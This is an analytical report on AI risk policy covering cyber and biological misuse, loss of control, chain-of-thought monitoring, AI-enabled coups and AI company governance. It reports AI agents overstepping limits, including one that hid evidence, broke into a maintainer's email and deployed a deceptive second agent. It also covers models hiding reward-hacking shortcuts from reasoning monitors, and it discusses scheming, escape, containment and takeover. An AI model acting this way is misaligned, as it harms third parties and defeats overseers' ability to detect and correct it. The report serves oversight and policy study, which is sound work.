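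### Repairing software for good

A software fix can permanently remove a weakness, but only after someone finds it, and ordinary testing misses many. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times without detecting the flaw.

Formal verification is more thorough because it proves mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input, or every input up to a certain size. This used to be extremely slow. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. AI models could make it much faster by writing the proofs. A computer can check these proofs, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them.

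Verified code is a rare case of early steering against misuse. If many programs depend on the same library, one proof protects all of them, and it remains valid until the code changes. But a proof covers only the property its writers specified, so it may rule out one kind of memory error and do nothing about a stolen password. Verified code also doesn't help a power station whose old software nobody can replace.

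Such places need ways of working without the software. *Small Wars Journal* cites the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted oil supplies to the American East Coast, and suggests that a key failing was poor planning for a manual shutdown and restart. It recommends keeping three backups for every essential system, as the American military does. It also points out that rescuers usually come from regions that a disaster has spared, but a cyberattack could hit many regions at once, so each would need its own supplies.

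### Biology: screening and its limits

A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and better algorithms do not cut the cost of obtaining these by anything close to sixfold a year. Defenders can therefore intervene at physical steps that remain difficult even after the AI model has spread.

The best-known example is DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. Refusing an order can stop an attack, and reporting it to the police may expose the attacker. Screening works whichever AI model the attacker used, unlike a safeguard inside a model.

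Even if 95 per cent of companies screen their orders, a determined attacker will look for the other 5 per cent. Screening also has to keep up with AI. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that existing screening software missed many AI-designed versions of harmful proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes that the United States and China agree on common safeguards for their models, so that attackers cannot just use models from the country with weaker rules. Michael O'Hanlon, replying in the same collection, supports the idea and favours screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools. But he expects biology and AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because laboratories and computers are less conspicuous than nuclear facilities.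 Governments have never managed to agree on how to verify compliance with the treaty that bans biological weapons.

If prevention fails, improving defenses offers much less hope against biological attacks than against hacking. A given level of hacking skill becomes less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find. Some people conclude that defenders need only keep their models ahead of the attackers'. Toner thinks this can work to some extent, as long as people have prepared to use the better models. A known pathogen does not become less dangerous in the same way. A better model might design a vaccine sooner, but until people received it, only general pandemic preparedness would protect them.

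In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens. Its length is uncertain. AISI's figures cover only hacking, and AISI cautions against using them to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

### The five questions

| | AI-aided hacking | AI-aided biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Do people know of the danger before they make the choice? | Yes, though jumps in ability can surprise them | Yes for known pathogens, less so for new ones |
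| Do few actors hold the choice? | At the frontier, but only for months | Few leading developers, but many DNA suppliers and laboratories |
| Does the choice last without constant enforcement? | Limits on access do not; verified code mostly does | No, screening and safeguards need upkeep |
| Is the danger gone once people have avoided it? | No | No |
| If it strikes, can people still respond and recover? | Usually, if they have backups and can work by hand | Only partly, and perhaps too late for many |

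Neither danger passes the test for early steering. A company can delay misuse by withholding a model, but the next company faces the same decision. The two dangers differ on the fifth question. Most victims of hacking can restore their systems, so a short delay followed by urgent repairs is a reasonable plan if somebody pays for the repairs. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that a damaged power-grid transformer can take years to replace, and people may die while a hospital is out of action.

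The case for nonproliferation is stronger for biological attacks than Toner's general argument implies. The harm is harder to reverse than harm from hacking, and far fewer people have a legitimate need for the dangerous knowledge than for help with programming, so identity checks would inconvenience fewer users. Expensive restrictions may be worth maintaining even if they only reduce the number of attempts.

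The proposed agreement on expert-level virology models would be easiest to reach while few countries can build them. Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the world's top models, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most relevant developers today. If the cost of reproducing a model keeps falling sixfold a year, the agreement would have to cover many more developers by 2030.

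## Can loss of control over AI be avoided early, and could people recover from it?

Many researchers think people have to avoid losing control of AI from the start, because an AI system that had escaped human control might interfere with every attempt to regain it. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in *Science*, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". A hospital, by contrast, can usually recover from a hacker's attack because the hacker cannot stop the repairs.

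The case for early steering rests on three claims: a capable system could defeat plans for recovery, only a few developers currently make the important choices, and people may not get a second chance. The evidence for each claim is mixed.

### Could an AI system defeat a recovery plan?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class this danger as an agency risk because the system might work against people's plans. For example, if people planned to switch off a data centre in an emergency, the system might first copy itself elsewhere or persuade the staff that the alarm was false.

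A small-scale example occurred in 2026, when AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports a lecture in which Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, described one run. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and a project maintainer obstructed it. The agent hid the evidence, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

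The agent attacked the human check on its behaviour, as the argument predicts, but people found out and corrected the problem. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it was able to resume most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The claim therefore depends on how capable the system is, because an agent that can deceive a software maintainer can't necessarily resist a government that is looking for it.

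### Do few developers make the choice?

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents inside leading developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A handful of companies like these could agree on a precaution far more easily than the thousands of people who might misuse a model.

Their agreement would cover only frontier models, though. If open-weight models are only months behind in whatever abilities make loss of control possible, as they are in hacking, other developers would soon have to take the same precaution, or someone would have to be able to contain their systems.

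### Will people get a second attempt?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for two decades, argued that people must get advanced AI right on the "first critical try", because a failure with a dangerously intelligent system would leave nobody to learn from it. Christiano agreed, but objected that people can first learn a lot from experiments and failures with weaker systems.

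In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has worked reliably on less important ones, and that a system which badly misinterprets its instructions would fail long before it could cause a catastrophe. If they are right, most failures will be small enough to correct.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Finding the cases was harder than fixing the cause. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January, which it found only in August while preparing transcripts to share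 with METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Passing many tests also doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that behaves well in 1,000 independent tests could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million tasks. That is acceptable if each failure does little harm, but not if a single one could do permanent harm.

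The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which would be false if the model recognised tests and behaved better during them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deception matters, but regard it as an engineering problem to solve during development and use. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if the first real opportunity to take control differs from anything developers can safely test. In that case, even correcting many small incidents would give people little evidence about how a large one would go.

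### Leaving the written reasoning alone

One proposed early step, which would take few resources, is to monitor the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. People or other AI models can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might work. The position paper's contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere. Today's models do only a limited amount of computation for each word they produce, so on a hard enough problem they have to write down intermediate steps and read them back. If a harmful plan is that difficult, the model can't easily leave it out of the text. Models also often write down their plans when they don't need to.

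The paper's subtitle calls this a "new and fragile opportunity", because ordinary decisions about training could destroy it. Heavy training on results alone might make the text drift from readable language, and a new type of model might reason without words. Developers might also penalise a model for what it writes. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well they can monitor their models, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

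The warning about penalties implies that developers should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If a model cheats and writes that it is cheating, it can avoid a penalty on the text either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. Cheating still earns points, so training may favour cheating without mentioning it.

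*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report as finding that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent.

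If those signs track the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. The number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46, about four times as many. Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the number of mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Researchers at OpenAI also reported in 2025 that a model they deliberately penalised for such thoughts learned to hide them.

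### Would the norm survive competition?

Google broke the norm unintentionally, so even a company that believes in it has to keep checking that it is following it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic disclosed exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". A deliberate change would be more worrying. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking.

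Each driver on Arthur's island gains by doing what the others do, but a developer gains nothing by matching rivals that leave their models' reasoning alone. If hidden reasoning made models cheaper or more capable, each company would have a reason to switch to it. Joe Benton, who contributed to the position paper while at Anthropic and later left the company, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

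Some pressure favors keeping models' reasoning readable. Engineers can use readable reasoning to find out why a model made a mistake, and large customers or regulators could insist on it. That might give the norm enough feedback to last, but nobody has arranged it yet.

The norm could also hold and still stop being useful, because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported for AISI that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored were weakening, some faster than expected. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant test did not exist. Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable*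 (2026) describes experiments that directly trained models to be easier to monitor, and succeeded, though it is unclear how well the gains would survive further training. Developers have other technical methods of overseeing AI, but none can yet guarantee that a model will behave as intended.

### Limiting AI that improves AI

A more direct step would be to limit the use of AI to develop more capable AI. Christiano expects AI itself to accelerate progress, as Nichols (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. Faster progress would leave less time to learn from small failures before a large one became possible.

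If AI sped up algorithmic progress, it would also shorten the adaptation buffer. With algorithms improving twice as fast, a group with $1 million could afford to reproduce a $100 million model after about 15 months instead of 31.

Christiano thinks AI companies should stop work on algorithms "right now", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). They would give up far more by doing so than by leaving a model's reasoning alone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's complaints about Anthropic. One is that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. Another is that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to unilaterally slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance of safety. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

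Somebody would also have to check that companies obeyed the limit. Inspectors would need to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, and even experts with unusual access find it hard to measure how much AI is speeding up research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. When METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

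The first four of the five questions show how the two proposals compare:

| | Leaving written reasoning alone | Limiting AI that improves AI |
|---|---|---|
| Do people know of the danger before they make the choice? | Yes | Yes, though they disagree about how close it is |
| Do few actors hold the choice? | Yes, at the frontier | Yes, but more as costs fall |
| Does the choice last without constant enforcement? | Doubtful, since companies break the norm by mistake and may gain by abandoning it | No, every developer has a strong reason to resume |
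| Is the danger gone once people have avoided it? | No, models may learn to plan without writing | No, but people have longer to prepare |

The norm on reasoning is a small enough burden to be worth keeping even if it only works for a few years. Limits on AI research are milder than the proposed bans on superintelligence, but they are still a burdensome form of prevention, and somebody would have to enforce them for as long as the danger lasted.

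### How close is the danger?

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the company's models in July was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or training intended to align them.

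METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

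Protection that comes from limited capabilities disappears as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a much more alarming forecast in Toronto in November: "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Under the definition quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the American military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin reports that the estimate for the next year alone was about 10 per cent.

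The two figures imply that if the first year passes safely, the chance of a takeover in the following two years is about 44 per cent, or roughly 25 per cent a year. These are one expert's judgements, and there have been no past takeovers from which to estimate a rate. They are compatible with METR's finding, because METR assessed models that existed in July 2026 and Christiano was mostly talking about models that companies have yet to build. If Christiano is even roughly right, governments have very little time to prepare.

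### Planning for an AI emergency

Researchers have done far more work on preventing loss of control than on what to do afterwards. Gruetzemacher (2026) tries to fill this gap with a framework that divides the task into response (containing the AI system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage). Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades incidents by how severe and how persistent they are. The mildest are deviations from what people intended. People might still regain control after a "bounded" loss of control, but not after a "strict" one.

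Someone has to notice a loss of control before anyone can respond to it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate. Whoever notices must then warn others who might face the same problem. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fifteen days is reasonable for learning from a failed test, but far too long if an AI system is copying itself onto other computers. Incidents can also cross borders, so Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that international bodies prepare protocols they can use without first negotiating a treaty.

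Containment is simplest while the system runs only on its developer's computers. The developer can disconnect them from the internet, cancel the system's passwords and stop the program. If a copy has moved to rented machines, the companies that own them have to find it and shut it down, possibly in several countries at once. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the RAND Corporation, recommends better protection for model weights. This is a preventive measure, but it would also make containment easier by helping to keep the model on the developer's computers.

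Officials also need to know in advance who can order a shutdown. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) lists loss of control as one of three scenarios the American government should plan for. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes using China's existing emergency system, which already has a chain of command for other disasters. RAND has run "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exercises, which simulate a meeting of senior American officials during an AI crisis. Such exercises can reveal that nobody has the authority or the telephone numbers that a written plan depends on.

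Vital services would have to keep working after the shutdown. If a hospital cannot treat patients without an AI service, switching the service off may kill people, and officials will hesitate even when they have good reason to act. They can act more quickly on an uncertain warning if hospitals, water companies and banks can work by hand for a few days. Managers can test this by turning off the AI during a quiet period and seeing what fails. The same preparation helps with power cuts and ransomware attacks, so it is worth paying for even if no AI system ever escapes.

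The last resorts are much worse. According to 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, a RAND analysis considered sending another AI to destroy the rogue one, shutting down the internet, and detonating nuclear weapons to produce an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics. The pulse could destroy equipment that hospitals and power stations need, and people would have to keep control of the AI they sent to destroy the rogue one. Michael Vermeer, a senior researcher at RAND, said the world is unprepared for a malicious AI that has spread around the globe.

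### Which failures could people contain?

AISI's experience suggests that emergency measures should work against an agent that misbehaves during a test. They should also work against a faulty update that makes thousands of copies of a model fail at once, if the affected services can run without the model. They might also be enough to contain an escaped copy if it needs a lot of expensive computing and has no reliable way to pay for it.

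The same measures would probably fail against a system that hid its aims until it had copies in many countries, control over important infrastructure or people willing to protect it. A reporting law doesn't help if nobody detects the incident, and officials can't enforce a shutdown order on machines they no longer control. The claim that people could not recover from failures this severe is convincing, so these failures have to be prevented.

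Preparation could make the most difference when a system is already dangerous but still depends on particular data centres, electricity supplies and human staff. If people respond within hours, the system may still be in one building, but after several weeks there may be copies that nobody knows how to find.

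## Can early rules stop AI from concentrating power permanently?

Even if AI systems followed every instruction, somebody could use them to seize power. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a very small group, or even one person, might carry out such an "AI-enabled coup" in an established democracy.

### Why a coup would need fewer people

Anyone who wants to rule a country by force needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out decrees, and workers to keep the electricity on, all of whom can refuse. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got in to vote down the declaration, and Yoon gave way within about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried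 out their orders half-heartedly.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of stopping it by refusing to take part. The chance that nobody stops it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, that chance would be about 90 per cent. Real people watch what others do, so their refusals are not independent, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer ways to fail.

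Davidson and colleagues thought this could happen in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, so that military robots would pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. A few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and persuasion until nobody could resist.

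No army can yet replace its soldiers with machines, but some organisations already have exclusive access to advanced AI. For example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. It had a good reason, but any restriction that keeps a capability from terrorists also means fewer people have it.

A coup of this kind might also lead to loss of control over AI. The plotters could not ask many people to check the AI systems they relied on, so a system with hidden aims would have an unusually good opportunity to pursue them.

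### Safeguards to put in place beforehand

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to write rules against helping anyone seize power, and to enforce them against their own executives. They also want companies to check their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several other organisations. They want governments to set out what they may legitimately use AI for, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army's robots came from four companies, one company's hidden instructions would affect only the robots it supplied.

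*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of a developer who tells an AI system to obey both the US Constitution and the President. The developer has to write a rule in advance for what the system should do if the President gives an order that might be unconstitutional, including how sure it must be before it refuses.

Settling this question now takes some lawyers and engineers. During a crisis, the President would have a strong interest in the answer and might already control the system. A government can also require in its first purchase contract that AI soldiers obey the law. If it waits until later, it might have to replace a whole army.

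Early rules are also easier to agree on. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually everyone in the United States might now accept that no tiny group should be able to take over the government. Once people can see that they could gain that much power, they will resist restrictions. This argument is good, but it has already weakened because a handful of companies and governments can see that they are likely to gain that power.

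### Which problems can wait?

Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, think almost everything except controlling it can wait. They reason that if the system is hostile, no other preparation will matter, and if it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems for them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a person who searches for new drugs by hand today will help patients only until the AI arrives. They use several tests to identify work that can't wait:

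| Reason not to wait | Example |
|---|---|
| The problem arrives before AI that can solve it | A group seizes a country using AI of intermediate ability, then controls whatever AI comes later |
| An early decision sets a precedent | Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that may affect how many drones they build |
| The work takes years, however good AI becomes | Countries have to negotiate treaties, and voters have to wait for elections to replace leaders |
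| People will agree only while they don't know who will win | Rival states promise to share the benefits of superintelligence |
| Early work changes when AI can help, whom it helps or what advice it gives | Officials who handle sensitive material get permission to use the best models |

Early agreements can last a long time. The last significant agreement on the use of outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to reach major new ones by around 2027. Sometimes the best early step is to postpone the problem. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other solar systems until people have had time to decide how to govern the settlements, with help from better AI.

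They also expect people to try to seize power before AI does. A takeover is easier for AI systems that are helping people who already have money, offices and allies.

They use the United States and China as an example of rival states, and argue that each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of it. Suppose each country has an even chance of winning the race, and the value it places on a share of the world is the square root of that share. Without a deal, each country's expected value is 0.5. If both agree beforehand that the winner will give the loser 20 per cent, it rises to 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2, or about 0.67, so both gain by signing.

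But once a country has won, keeping the promise lowers the value of the outcome to that country from 1 to 0.89, and the loser may have no way to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that a binding deal is possible in principle. The deal would be more credible if each side could verify, before either had won, that the other's AI systems would honour it.

On these tests, they would start work now on the risks of takeovers, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power and damage to society's ability to reason. They would also prepare for decisions about the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. Nanotechnology and technology for shaping people's preferences can mostly wait, though a few people should still become experts in them.

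### How much is early work worth?

Some AI strategists would postpone more, arguing that AI will soon do over 100 times as much strategic thinking as people do now. A person who works now on a question that can wait might therefore add less than 1 per cent of the apparent value. Even for coups that require very advanced AI, these strategists would leave detailed defences until later. For now, they would build coalitions against such coups and work out which checks and balances AI will break.

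A critic of this view objected that nobody can be sure the extra work will get done in time. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI later does 100 times as much work on a question and a 50 per cent chance that it does no appreciable amount. If an hour of work today is worth 1 without that help and 0.01 with it, its expected value is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

The prospect of AI help roughly halves the value of the work, so a question more than twice as valuable as the alternatives is still the better choice. At a 90 per cent chance of help, the value falls to about 0.11, a large reduction but not a reason to stop entirely.

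The same reasoning applies to dividing a research team between questions. Say 30 researchers face two equally important questions, and AI has a 50 per cent chance of making work on one unnecessary. If the benefit of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working on a question, about 10 should work on that one and 20 on the other, more urgent question. At 90 per cent, the split would be about 3 to 27.

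Supporters of postponement reply that the chance that someone will think harder about a question before it matters is sometimes well above 90 per cent. For example, people before the industrial revolution could have safely assumed that somebody would think harder about space travel before anyone went to the Moon. The critic doubts that many questions are so safe to postpone, because AI may improve at engineering sooner than at philosophy, and outsiders may not have access to the best models.

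Access to AI matters especially for concentration of power, because the people with the most AI help may be the ones others need protection from. The calculation also covers only thinking, while buying from several suppliers or passing a law takes years even if everyone already knows what to do.

### Could anyone hold power for ever?

MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that advanced AI could make lock-in last far longer than before. The first emperor of China's Qin dynasty expected the dynasty to rule for ten thousand generations, but it fell after about 15 years. Regimes can fall because rulers die, their successors want different things, their subordinates desert them or foreign armies invade.

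AI could weaken all of these causes of change. Software can be copied exactly, so a system with the ruler's goals could run indefinitely without those goals changing. It could also watch for rebels and run a police force that never deserted. If the regime controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign army to defeat it.

The opposing view is that later events usually overwhelm attempts to shape the far future. An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of being undone each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI reduced the annual chance to 0.01 per cent, the arrangement would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. The dispute is therefore about whether AI could reduce the annual chance that much. Nobody has evidence from a real case, and a regime that depended on AI might collapse because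 of a technical fault that nobody was left to fix.

Washing out would also affect rules meant to protect people. A law with a 1 per cent annual chance of repeal is no more likely to last a thousand years than a dictatorship with the same annual chance of collapse. But the law may not need to last that long. If the greatest danger comes during a 20-year transition to advanced AI, the law has an 82 per cent chance of surviving it. The objection is therefore much stronger against detailed plans for the distant future than against safeguards for the next two decades.

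### Anthropic's control structure

AI companies have already written some rules about who controls them. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust while the company was still small. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that the trustees would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, added a special share for the seven co-founders.

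| Who | What they control | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No say in general shareholder votes, and no expiry date |
| The co-founders' company | 50.1% of general votes, including those that elect the other three directors | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in it for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of general votes | Decisive only if most of the founders cannot agree |
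| Other employees | Votes on a few specified matters | No financial rights attached to these votes |

Anthropic's dual-class share structure firmly secures the founders' voting majority. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares and could give away 98 per cent without losing that majority. Issuing more shares to the public does not dilute it either. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' special share lapses, making it harder for a buyer to replace the board quickly.

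The structure constrains the company's conduct much less. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that nothing in the filing seemed to require the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its mission against its shareholders' profits, but experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think it has wide leeway to judge its own performance. One of them, Sarah Kreps, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly.

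Several parties would have to agree to change the structure, but most of them are insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders also helped choose the original trustees, and trustees elect their own successors. Outsiders have had trouble checking the terms. On 7 October, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, complained that the trust agreement was still secret, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported the same two weeks later. The trust had also left one of its board seats empty, so there were three directors on each side, and the chief executive, a founder, could break a tie.

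These rules limit the power of investors, who might otherwise push the company to take more risks for profit, but they entrench the power of the founders and trustees. The trust could still restrain the founders, because its four directors would have the majority needed to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, he returned within days and most of the directors responsible left.

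Anthropic's trust is better protected from investors than OpenAI's board was, but not from a revolt by employees. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI has since made an agreement with California's attorney general under which its safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Neither company's rules can stop a government from seizing its models, or a rival with weaker rules from overtaking it.

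### Living with a rival's lead

A state might also use AI to dominate other states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seems about to give one of them a monopoly on superintelligence. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre.

Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, considers this threat neither believable nor safe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without resorting to nuclear war. Neither would know exactly when to attack, so each would watch the other's progress with growing suspicion and might start a war by mistake.

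Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists with biological weapons. Each would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and gather intelligence on the other's progress. Most importantly, each would make itself harder to defeat by protecting its infrastructure, spreading out its data centres and preparing to operate without some of its systems.

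In Mazarr's view, peace during the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike, so neither could gain by striking first. A country that could still retaliate after an AI-aided attack would likewise have less reason to panic about a rival's lead.

This depends on the lead growing gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and expects discoveries to take years to become weapons or products. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a country six months behind would be missing five years' worth of progress.

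Even that might be survivable. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs at first, and a single case can't show what a government would do with a larger advantage. Mazarr also accepts that leaders who wrongly believed a decisive moment was near might still act rashly.

Some of this resilience could make a domestic coup easier. A government that hides its data centres from a foreign enemy also hides them from journalists and perhaps from its own legislature. Mazarr's plan would be safer if a court or a legislative committee could inspect the hidden sites.

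### Do courts, elections and a free press count as resilience?

Courts, elections and a free press are forms of resilience because they help a society respond to and recover from an abuse of power, whoever is responsible. They work best while the abuse is still limited. A newspaper can expose a company's secret deal with a minister, a court can cancel the deal, and voters can remove the minister.

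Courts and elections rely on people to carry out their decisions. South Korea's Constitutional Court could remove a president because officials obeyed the ruling. If AI systems loyal to the president had staffed the police and the ministries, the same ruling could have had no effect. Elections are also slow, since a government that has just won one may have four or five years before the next, long enough for AI to change a great deal.

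These institutions would therefore probably not survive a complete seizure of power, so people have to strengthen them beforehand. One way is to make AI systems in the police and armed forces obey court orders, and to keep enough people in those services who could refuse unlawful orders. Another is to give judges, legislators and journalists AI as capable as the AI used by the people they scrutinize. MacAskill and Moorhouse warned in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public. People could also lose influence slowly, without a coup, if institutions stopped needing them.

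The five questions give different answers for a coup and for domination by a foreign state:

| | AI-enabled coup | Domination by one state |
|---|---|---|
| Do people know of the danger before they make the choice? | Yes, in outline | Yes, but they may misjudge how close a rival is |
| Do few actors hold the choice? | Yes, but they are also the likeliest to benefit | Yes, mainly two governments |
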